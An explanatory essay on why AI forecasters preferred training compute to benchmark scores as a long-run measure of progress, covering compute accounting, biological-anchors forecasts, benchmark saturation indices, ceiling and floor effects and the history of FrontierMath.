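# Why forecasters distrusted benchmarks as long-run measures of AI progress

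## Benchmarks, training compute, and what a long-run measure has to do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Both are used to measure AI progress, and anyone comparing two models released around the same time will normally look at benchmarks. Forecasters who look decades ahead have often preferred compute, and they have raised five objections to benchmarks: models reach the top scores too quickly; scores have a ceiling and a floor; the questions may have appeared in the training data; different tests have no common scale; and a high score is weak evidence of economic impact.

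Funders use such forecasts to decide how to spend money. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that the organisation wanted to know whether AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution was plausible within 10 to 20 years. If so, it could work with the institutions and researchers already in the field. If the wait was more like 40 to 80 years, supporting high-school students or educational projects that take a generation to produce results would start to look better. To choose between those plans, a funder needs a quantity that people could measure in 1990, can measure today and will still be able to measure in 2040.

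### What a benchmark score is

The simplest benchmarks work like school exams. Researchers write hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, put them to every model and report the share each model gets right. Other benchmarks give the model a task, such as fixing a bug in real software, and automatically check whether the fix works. The result is usually a percentage, which depends as much on the test as on the model. A score of 25% may reflect only guessing if each question has four options, but the same score on research-level mathematics would indicate a very capable model.

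*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as test data and a metric that together represent a task or set of abilities, and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared framework for comparing methods. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) uses nearly the same definition but extends it to tests in which people interact with the model.

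Under this definition, someone has to claim that the questions represent an ability, and that claim may be wrong. The definition also makes choosing between methods part of a benchmark's purpose. The Common Task Framework, from which modern AI benchmarks descend, arose in the 1980s in response to the charge that attractive theories had distracted a field from actual performance. Before that, according to Raji and colleagues, people used benchmarks to choose between computers. A benchmark used to pick the better of two methods this year does not need to stay meaningful for fifty years.

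### How to count training compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, which combines an input with a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to produce an output. Holden Karnofsky compares training to a massive amount of trial and error in his lay summary of his colleague Cotra's work (*Forecasting transformative AI*, 2021). In the forward pass, the network takes an example and computes an answer. In the backward pass, a further calculation works out how each parameter should change to improve the answer. Training then adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next example.

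Nearly all of this is multiplying and adding. One multiplication or one addition counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP in the whole training run. (FLOP/s, with the extra letter, is a speed: operations per second.)

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set out two ways of counting training compute in *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis for OpenAI. Their unit, the petaflop/s-day, is 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in total. Their worked examples included AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network.

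The first method counts operations in the network itself. AlexNet needs about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps to process one image, and each step is two operations. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, so the two together cost three times the forward pass alone. The training set held 1.2 million images, and AlexNet went through it 90 times:

1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP = 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

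(The rounded inputs multiply out to 4.9 × 10^17; the total above is OpenAI's.)

The alternative is to ignore the network and look at the hardware. AlexNet's makers reported that training took between five and six days on two graphics chips. Each chip had a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at their peak, and OpenAI assumed from its own experience that these managed 33% of it:

2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP = 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

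The two answers differ by about 7%, although they start from quite different facts. OpenAI ran the same cross-check on other systems where it had the information. These are its results in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Task | Operations counted | Chips × days × utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | recognising images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | recognising images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
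| Deep Speech 2 | transcribing speech | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing networks | 22 | 31 |

The gap between the columns never exceeds about 40%, while the systems themselves differ by a factor of about 4,000. This is good evidence that compute can be counted, at least when developers publish the details. OpenAI claimed to be accurate only to within a factor of two or three, and some of its other figures involve guesswork. For one production translation system, the analysts knew the size of the training set only to within a factor of ten, so they took the middle of the range and multiplied their result by about 32. For systems older than 2012, they aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

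Language models allow a short cut. Such a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in the forward pass each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. With the factor of three for the two passes, that makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, some 670,000 times AlexNet's total. No benchmark could test both models, because AlexNet labels photographs and GPT-3 writes prose, but their training compute can still be compared.

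### Five requirements

Each complaint against benchmarks implies something that a long-run measure has to do.

1. It must keep discriminating. When the best models of the day differ in ability, their readings must differ too. A benchmark fails here once it reaches saturation, the state in which the best models score near its top and it can no longer tell them apart.
2. It must have no near limits. The weakest and the strongest model in the series must both fall inside its range.
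3. It must resist training aimed at it. A higher reading should mean a more able model, and not one that has seen the questions or drilled on their type.
4. It must use one unit, so that a reading from 2015 and a reading from 2035 are amounts of the same thing.
5. It must track what matters in the world, which for most forecasters means the work that AI can do and the effect on the economy.

A benchmark saturates when the best models of the time score near its maximum, but its scoring rule limits what it can measure from the start, because models can't score below the minimum or above the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each limit. The first GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's language models of 2018 and 2019, would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.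 Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would probably both score near the top of WinoGrande, a test of common sense about short sentences. So a benchmark can distinguish this year's best models well and still be useless for most of the period that a forecaster cares about.

A benchmark can fail to resist training in two ways. The first is contamination, when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. This can happen by accident, since developers gather text from much of the web. The second is training on the test task, when developers prepare a model for the kind of question in a benchmark without using the questions themselves. This isn't cheating, and the model may get better at something useful, but its score will rise faster than its general ability.

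Compute satisfies the fourth requirement by construction, but a good unit does not guarantee that a measure is relevant. OpenAI introduced compute in 2018 as a measure of one input to AI progress, so a forecaster who uses it still needs evidence about how much progress that input produces.

### How compute became the forecasters' variable

Forecasts based on computing power long predate the current benchmarks. The roboticist Hans Moravec published comparisons between computers and brains starting in the late 1980s, and Cotra, describing this tradition to Filan, also credited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These forecasters estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then used the falling price of computing to project when a machine of that speed would cost $1,000 or $10,000. They expected human-level AI at about that time, and their forecasts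 tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra objected that they accounted for the cost of running a program as capable as a brain but underestimated the cost of finding one, which for a neural network means training it.

In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Amodei and Hernandez named three drivers of AI progress: better algorithms, more data and more compute. They wrote that the first two are hard to track, but compute is "unusually quantifiable". They considered the compute used to train a single model the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, that number grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

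OpenAI's analysts justified tracking compute by its advantages over data and algorithms, which are also inputs, so their argument doesn't depend on benchmarks being bad. They also noted that their series would miss some advances. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, slightly less than VGG had needed for image recognition. The growth trend was less reliable than the compute counts, and Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, later found OpenAI's growth rate too high.

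Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) used training compute to build a full forecast, which people now call biological anchors. Cotra asked when a project could first afford to train a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did if copies of it were used everywhere. More concretely, she meant that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

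The forecast divides the compute needed by the compute available. Write R for the FLOP that training would take with the algorithms of 2020, E(t) for the factor by which better algorithms have cut that requirement by year t, and A(t) for the FLOP that a leading project can buy in year t, which is its budget times the FLOP per dollar. Training becomes affordable in the first year when

R / (E(t) × A(t)) ≤ 1

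According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, Cotra assumed three trends. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and eventually level off. Better algorithms would halve the amount of computation required every two to three years. Spending would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

R is much harder, because nobody has trained such a model. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, put its speed at around 10^15 FLOP/s, and worked out the requirement in six ways:

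| Anchor | What sets the compute needed | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-like model; 1 to 1,000 seconds per training example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same; 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same; 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
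| Genome | a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. For the neural-network anchors, Cotra supposed a model about ten times the size of the brain estimate. She inferred its number of parameters from the proportions of existing networks, and the number of training examples from the number of parameters. The product of the model's computation per second, the number of examples and the length of one example is the training compute. The length is the contentious part. A language model gets feedback after every word, while a program that plays the video game StarCraft may wait ten minutes to learn whether it has won. Nobody knew which of these cases the training of a transformative model would resemble. (The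 seconds are subjective ones: one second is the time a model takes to process what a person processes in a second.)

A rough calculation shows how the division produces a date. GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon figure is 3 × 10^34, which is 10^11 times as much, or about 36.5 doublings. Cheaper chips contribute 0.4 doublings a year, better algorithms about 0.4 and bigger budgets 0.5, so the gap closes in 28 years, in 2048. Cotra's full model, with all six anchors, faster spending growth up to 2025 and limits on later growth, gave a median of about 2050, a date that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) judged no longer plausible.

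By the same calculation, a threefold error in counting a training run's compute, the outer edge of OpenAI's margin, moves the date by little more than a year. A tenfold error in R moves it by about two and a half years, and Cotra told Filan that her estimate of R spanned some 22 orders of magnitude. Good units made it possible to state the forecast and argue with it, but most of the uncertainty lay in R, which nobody could count.

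Epoch AI's summary also explains why compute seemed the right thing to track. Many successful algorithms had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers got more compute. Compute had grown far more than algorithmic efficiency. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's training error from its size, data and compute, suggested that adding compute would bring regular improvements. Compute was also convenient to measure, whereas data and algorithms, Epoch AI remarked, have no standard units. Karnofsky, who found the method the most informative one available, warned that it treats computing power as the bottleneck. A project also has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to let a model attempt the relevant task an enormous number of times.

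### When the complaints arrived

Cotra distrusted benchmark results in a limited way. Her report needed an estimate of how fast algorithms improve, and some of the best evidence came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate, partly because such results come from narrow problems with well-defined benchmarks, which large groups of researchers can optimise for directly, whereas nobody could yet optimise directly for a transformative model. This is the complaint about training for the test, but she applied it to one input of her model, not to benchmarks as a record of AI progress.

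She came closer to that in the interview, when Filan asked why she had not simply drawn a line through what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today. Cotra called this "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and replied that people cannot agree on the vertical axis. She had heard that AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was therefore a thousand years away. She had also heard that it had solved vision, hearing, movement and language, which only needed to be combined, and was therefore a couple of years away. She thought biological anchors offered something "at least a little bit more measurable". Her point resembles the complaint about a missing common scale, but she was talking about people's impressions of AI, not scores on particular tests.

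One reviewer of the *Draft report on AI timelines*, writing on the forum where Cotra posted it, had a different objection. The reviewer ranked extrapolation of AI performance among the "lower-tier" methods, alongside forecasting the climate by extending a graph of past temperatures, and compared Cotra's framework to a real climate model. This objection would apply even if benchmarks were flawless, because it is to forecasting an outcome without modelling its causes.

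The fuller lists of objections date from 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Kwa, West and colleagues objected that benchmarks often consist of artificial tasks with little economic value, that they saturate more and more quickly, and that there was no general way to compare one benchmark with another, which ruled out any meaningful comparison between GPT-2 and a model of 2025. They also made a complaint outside the usual five, that benchmark designers often pick tasks because current models fail them, which biases the comparison with people. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, argued that benchmarks saturate within years or even months, that a benchmark can't distinguish between models that are too weak or too strong for it, and that two models can be compared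 only if both have taken the same test.

Neither of these opening cases is about contamination, although Kwa and colleagues plainly had it in mind, since one of their checks used uncontaminated tasks from METR's internal work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that benchmarks degrade through contamination, saturation and optimisation pressure, in that order. Language models drafted most of this report from the research organisation RAND, and researchers then checked and revised it. It says that compute trends, by contrast, carry a genuine predictive signal because they follow from the economics of hardware. The report combines distrust of benchmarks and confidence in compute in one assessment, whereas OpenAI had recommended compute on its own merits eight years earlier.

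The two groups behind the fuller lists of 2025 thought that test results, with enough correction, could support a long-run measure, and neither turned to compute. Kwa and colleagues proposed the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Ho and colleagues combined results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They considered it an advantage that this method assumes nothing about how ability grows with training compute.

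## How quickly benchmarks stop telling the best models apart

Forecasters who complain that benchmarks saturate too quickly are making a short argument:

1. A trend over decades needs many readings from the same instrument.
2. A benchmark gives useful readings on the best models for only a few years.
3. So no single benchmark can carry a forecast over decades.

The first premise is hard to deny. Three yearly scores fit a straight line, an exponential curve and the start of an S-shaped curve about equally well, but those curves give very different scores twenty years later. The conclusion follows only for single benchmarks, since a chain of them might serve as a long-run measure if someone could put their results on one scale. The second premise is a factual claim about how long benchmarks last, and testing it requires a more exact definition of saturation.

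### Saturation, stagnation and human level

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but not close to that limit, the benchmark has stagnated. The models may all share a weakness, or the test may be too noisy or too crude to separate them. Either way, a new kind of model may later pull ahead and make the test useful again.

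Something similar happened to FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath collection. Tier 4 began as 50 research-level problems. In Epoch AI's comparison, published as *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro led with 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference Epoch AI did not consider significant. The test could not separate the two best models in that comparison, even though both had failed most of the problems. Within a year or so, however, leading models were many points apart.

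Models can reach human level on a benchmark before it stops telling the best ones apart. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes a grade-school mathematics test that OpenAI researchers gave to children aged nine to twelve and to a model about five years ago. The children scored 60% and the model scored 55%, so the model had nearly caught up, but better models could still score up to 45 points higher. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition for this reason, and also because good human baselines are often missing or inconsistent.

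### The saturation index

To find out how common the problem is, Akhtar and colleagues turn the first condition into a number between 0 and 1. They calculate it from the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ (both as fractions) and the number of questions n.

A model's score would change somewhat if it faced different questions of the same kind. The standard error estimates the typical size of that change, and for the gap between two models it is roughly

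standard error = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

In the ordinary formula for sampling error, m is simply n. The index uses the square root of n by default. The next step is to divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / standard error

The index is then exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call values between 0.01 and 0.3 low, values of at least 0.7 high, and values of at least 0.9 very high.

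For a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a best score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 90%, the standard error is √(0.1636 / √1,000), or about 0.072. Dividing the 0.02 gap between the scores by 0.072 gives R = 0.28. The index is then exp(−0.28²), or about 0.93, which is very high saturation.

When the same formula uses all 1,000 questions, the standard error drops to 0.0128 and R rises to 1.56. The index for the same five models on the same test falls from nearly the top of the scale to about 0.09, nearly the bottom.

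Under the default setting, a test of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. Using the full size multiplies R² by 31.6, and because R² is in an exponent, a moderate change in the assumed noise changes the index enormously. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full size the largest tests would look unsaturated almost regardless of the scores. The square root is a sensible compromise for comparing benchmarks of very different sizes, but it does not estimate any single benchmark's sampling error.

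When they switched from the square root to the full size, the order of the benchmarks stayed mostly the same (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. So the index is more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

The paper gives five worked cases. The last column below applies the same formula to them with the full number of questions:

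| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, default | Index, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Only LiveBench stays in the high band. Its best models scored about 79%, so it is a case of stagnation. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, drops to the low band even though its five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

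A benchmark can have a low index and still fail to separate the top models. A conventional 95% significance test requires R to be at least 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. R is below 1.96 for the invented benchmark above, even at its full size, and for MATH-500, where it is 1.4.

The index also doesn't measure how far scores are from 100%, because Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far in place of the ceiling. A two-point gap between scores near 50% gives a higher index than the same gap near 90%, because scores in the middle of the range are noisier. The second half of the definition, which separates saturation from stagnation, has no effect on the index.

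### What the surveys found

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks. They collected candidates from 61 reports by major developers and from highly cited papers, and kept those with clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards. They then added others to fill gaps, for instance in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format, origin and known faults.

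Saturation was high or very high in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high in 14. The index cannot detect a ceiling, so the 29 may include stagnated benchmarks as well as saturated ones. The number would also change with a different setting for test size. "Nearly half" is a fair description of this sample under this setting, but not a fixed rate for the field.

In a regression on all the recorded properties, age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, while those with more questions tended to be less so. The result for test size follows partly from the formula, in which a larger n lowers the index for any given gap. Adding questions is still useful, because it lets a test detect smaller differences between models.

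The evidence that older benchmarks are more likely to be saturated is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Of benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation problems, reasonably treats the trend as suggestive rather than as a law of benchmark ageing.

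The youngest group matters more to the forecaster's second premise than the slope does. More than two in five of these benchmarks had lost most of their power to separate the leading models before they were two years old. The oldest group fits the complaint less well, because nearly half of the benchmarks over five years old had not reached the high band. Some of those may have stayed below it because nobody has tested the current leaders on them, which could leave the five best entries far apart. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that many leaderboards omit recent models.

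Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference. Akhtar and colleagues had expected private tests to last longer because their questions should be less likely to leak, and they describe that hypothesis as rejected. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. They also found no clear difference between multiple-choice and open-ended tests, and those groups were much closer in size (28 and 31). Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, but the groups differed in age, which makes that comparison uncertain.

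An earlier study was much broader and more descriptive. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, took 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public repository of AI results. They followed the record score on each benchmark and used a clustering algorithm to sort the curves by shape. Only benchmarks with at least five successive records over at least a year qualified, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks:

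| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| a plateau, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

A curve in this study may plateau because the benchmark has reached its ceiling, the technology has stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. These causes can't be distinguished from the clustering, because Ott and colleagues rescaled every curve to run from its own lowest score to its own highest. After rescaling, a benchmark stuck at 60% looks the same as one stuck at 99%.

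More than a fifth of the curves were flat or nearly flat before rising sharply (last row of the table). A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat stretch and declared the test finished, or the underlying problem intractable, would have been wrong. The scores in this analysis end in mid-2021, before most of today's language benchmarks existed, so the percentages describe an older generation of tests.

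Under the forecasters' first premise, a long-run measure needs many results from the same benchmark, but Ott and colleagues found that most benchmarks have too few. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more points in time, and only about 17% had curves long enough to cluster. The true figures are probably higher, because a spot check suggested that the repository captured only about a third of record-setting results. Even so, many series end because people stop adding results, well before any model reaches the maximum score.

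Well-known tests can also stop telling the best models apart. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers reported no score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500 or on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The omission is understandable, since several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU. But a missing score does not prove saturation, because developers may also drop a test because of its cost or because another test makes their model look better.

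### How long recent benchmarks lasted

Epoch AI and more than 60 mathematicians created FrontierMath because earlier mathematics tests no longer distinguished the best models. The first set had 300 unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them when it appeared in November 2024. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve the hardest problems for several years. But reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved so quickly that Epoch AI added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, in July 2025.

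The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that the best Tier 4 score at launch was about 5%. Together, the models tested by then had solved three problems, and they did so by making correct assumptions without properly justifying them. Epoch AI warned on its page of sample problems that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

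After GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, Gemini 3 Pro raised the record to 19%, and GPT-5.2 Pro raised it to 31% by solving 15 of the 48 problems used for testing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

In June 2026 Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected edition that repaired 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on it and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem no model had solved before. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated 14 months after its launch.

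Tier 4 supports the complaint and also shows a problem that the complaint leaves out. Scores rose from 38% to 75% across two editions of the test, the second made because faulty questions had limited what models could score on the first. Some of the gain came from better models and some from better questions, and the published scores do not show how much came from each. A forecaster who drew one line through all 14 months would be combining results from two different tests with the same name.

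The saturation index would not have shown that Tier 4 had reached the end of its usefulness. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the 43-problem edition, Claude Fable 5 about 90%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83% and GPT-5.5 about 75%. With the default setting and the gap from first to fourth place, these scores give an index of about 0.2, which is low because the test separated the four models well. But it could not separate the models that came after Astra, because only 2.4 points remained, about the value of a single problem.

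The index describes how far apart today's leading models are, which is what someone choosing between them needs to know. A forecaster needs to know whether next year's model will have room to score higher, which the index doesn't measure. A benchmark can run out of room for higher scores while its index is still low, and a stagnated benchmark with a very high index can remain useful to forecasters for years.

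Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of very hard academic questions, did well on the index, scoring 0.22, the lowest of the paper's five worked cases. More than 11 points separated the first model from the fifth. The leaderboards that Akhtar and colleagues print in full are from 2025, with Grok 4, o3 and GPT-5 among the leaders. By their definition, such a result holds only for the models compared, so it cannot show how well the exam separates the models of late 2026.

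Other replacements followed a similar pattern. MATH-500's problems date from 2021, when the best model in the original paper scored 6.9%. By 2025 the top score was 99.2%. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.8% in late 2023 to 87.7% in about two years. According to the assessment of Indian models, developers now favour GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the puzzle tests ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 over MMLU and MATH-500. ARC-AGI-2 was a harder successor to an earlier test, and developers already report results on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, alongside it.

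These are well-known tests that strong models overtook, so we can't infer a benchmark's typical lifetime from them. But even on benchmarks that experts built to last, models can go from getting almost every question wrong to getting almost every question right in one to four years, so the second premise holds for this kind of test.

Replacing each test as models approach its maximum score keeps a useful benchmark available at every date, but it doesn't produce a continuous series. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, found that scores passed 90% at different times on different tests. The set of tests that could still tell models apart kept changing, which made comparisons over the whole period harder. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving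 rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

A benchmark that no longer separates the best models may still separate the rest. For example, *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) selected questions about Taiwan to be neither too easy nor too hard for the models available on 24 August 2026. Newer models moved past that level of difficulty within about six weeks, but in mid-October the public leaderboard still spread 108 models over more than 90 points.

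The designers therefore distinguish the short period when a test is centred on the best models from the much longer period when it separates models in general. During the longer period, the test can help a buyer compare cheap models or a historian place an old one, but it is little help in forecasting what the best models will do in 2040.

Researchers have also looked for differences between models in their correct answers. Two models may both solve a problem, one directly and the other after several wrong turns, and receive the same score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences can predict ability on harder problems. For each past half-year, the researchers took the questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly and treated these as a saturated test. They then gave an AI judge only the correct solutions,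 asked it to compare them in pairs, and used the comparisons to estimate how well newer models would do on the remaining questions.

For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method reduced the prediction error more than fivefold compared with assuming that every new model was as capable as the average of the earlier ones. This means that a saturated test still contains information that its scores no longer show. But the method was unreliable over time. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat that simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which were the most important recent change in how models work. A long-run measure has to stay accurate when the way models work changes.

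### When saturation means mastery

A more basic reply to the complaint is that models may reach the top of a test because they have learned to do the task. Akhtar and colleagues themselves regard saturation as neutral in itself, and convergence near the maximum as good news if the benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability. OpenAI's best model easily passed the grade-school mathematics test in 2023. It would be strange to count that as a defect of the test, since the researchers used the test to find out when a model could do sums of this kind.

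The reply works when the forecaster's question is about the task. Someone asking in 2021 when AI would handle grade-school word problems needed a test with a clear endpoint. A benchmark's saturation gives a date for that, and a collection of such dates is a useful record of what AI could do and when. The reply doesn't work when scores stagnate, because LiveBench's top models were stuck together at 79% and had clearly not mastered its tasks.

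The reply also fails when the test covers only part of the ability people care about. Some evidence suggests that success on FrontierMath Tier 4 reflects mathematical skill. According to QbitAI, Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. But in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra succeeded on two, or 3%. A forecaster who read 97.6% as mastery of research mathematics would have badly misjudged how much was left to do.

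Even when models have completely mastered a task, the reply does not refute the original argument, because tracking a trend over decades requires measurements from both before and after that point.

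## Scores that cannot rise above a ceiling or fall below a floor

A benchmark has a ceiling and a floor from the start, though it saturates only as models improve. A ceiling effect occurs when two models of different ability get nearly the same score because both are too strong for the test, and a floor effect occurs when both are too weak. The two limits also distort the scores between them, so a gain of one percentage point can mean a little progress or a lot.

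### Equal steps in ability, unequal steps in score

Ho and colleagues describe this distortion with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope a depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a = 1, four equal increases in capability raise its score to 73, 88, 95 and 98%, so the first adds 23 points and the fourth adds 3.

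The right-hand column shows what a forecaster would predict by drawing a straight line through the middle of the curve, from 27% to 73%:

| Steps above or below the test's difficulty | Score on the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | −42% |
| −3 | 5% | −19% |
| −2 | 12% | 4% |
| −1 | 27% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 119% |
| 4 | 98% | 142% |

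If models gain one step a year, the line reaches 100% a little over two years after the midpoint, but the real score at that point is about 90%. Someone who then sees the score rise from 95% to 98% may conclude that progress has slowed, although the models are improving as fast as before.

A straight line fitted to scores near the floor makes the opposite error and underestimates later scores. Over one year the score rises from 1.8% to 4.7%. At that rate it would take another 15 years to reach 50%, but on the S-curve it takes three.

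Ho and colleagues assumed the S-shape, partly for simplicity and partly because scores roughly follow it as time passes or compute grows. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their fitted curves accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores on average.

### Where the limits really lie

The real ceiling is often below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes, and a model that answers correctly loses the point when the key is wrong. Guessing also earns points, about 25% of them when there are four options, so the real floor is often above 0%. A four-option test with wrong keys for 5% of its questions therefore has a range of only about 70 points between guessing and answering every question correctly.

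FrontierMath shows that errors can lower a benchmark's ceiling without anyone noticing. Expert mathematicians had vetted its problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected edition in June. It had repaired 123 of the 300 problems in the base set, Tiers 1–3, and removed another 5. Including the 19 changes to Tier 4, the corrections affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%.

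Each FrontierMath problem is scored one point or zero, so a correct answer gets no point if the answer key is wrong. If this had happened on all 147 faulty problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58%. The actual ceiling was somewhere between 58% and 100%, because correct answers may still have been accepted on some of those problems.

In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI had already looked for a limit by running models many times and counting every problem they solved at least once. ChatGPT Agent solved 49% of the problems in at least one of 16 runs. GPT-5 solved 46% over 32 runs, including only one problem that no other run had solved. Extra attempts brought diminishing gains.

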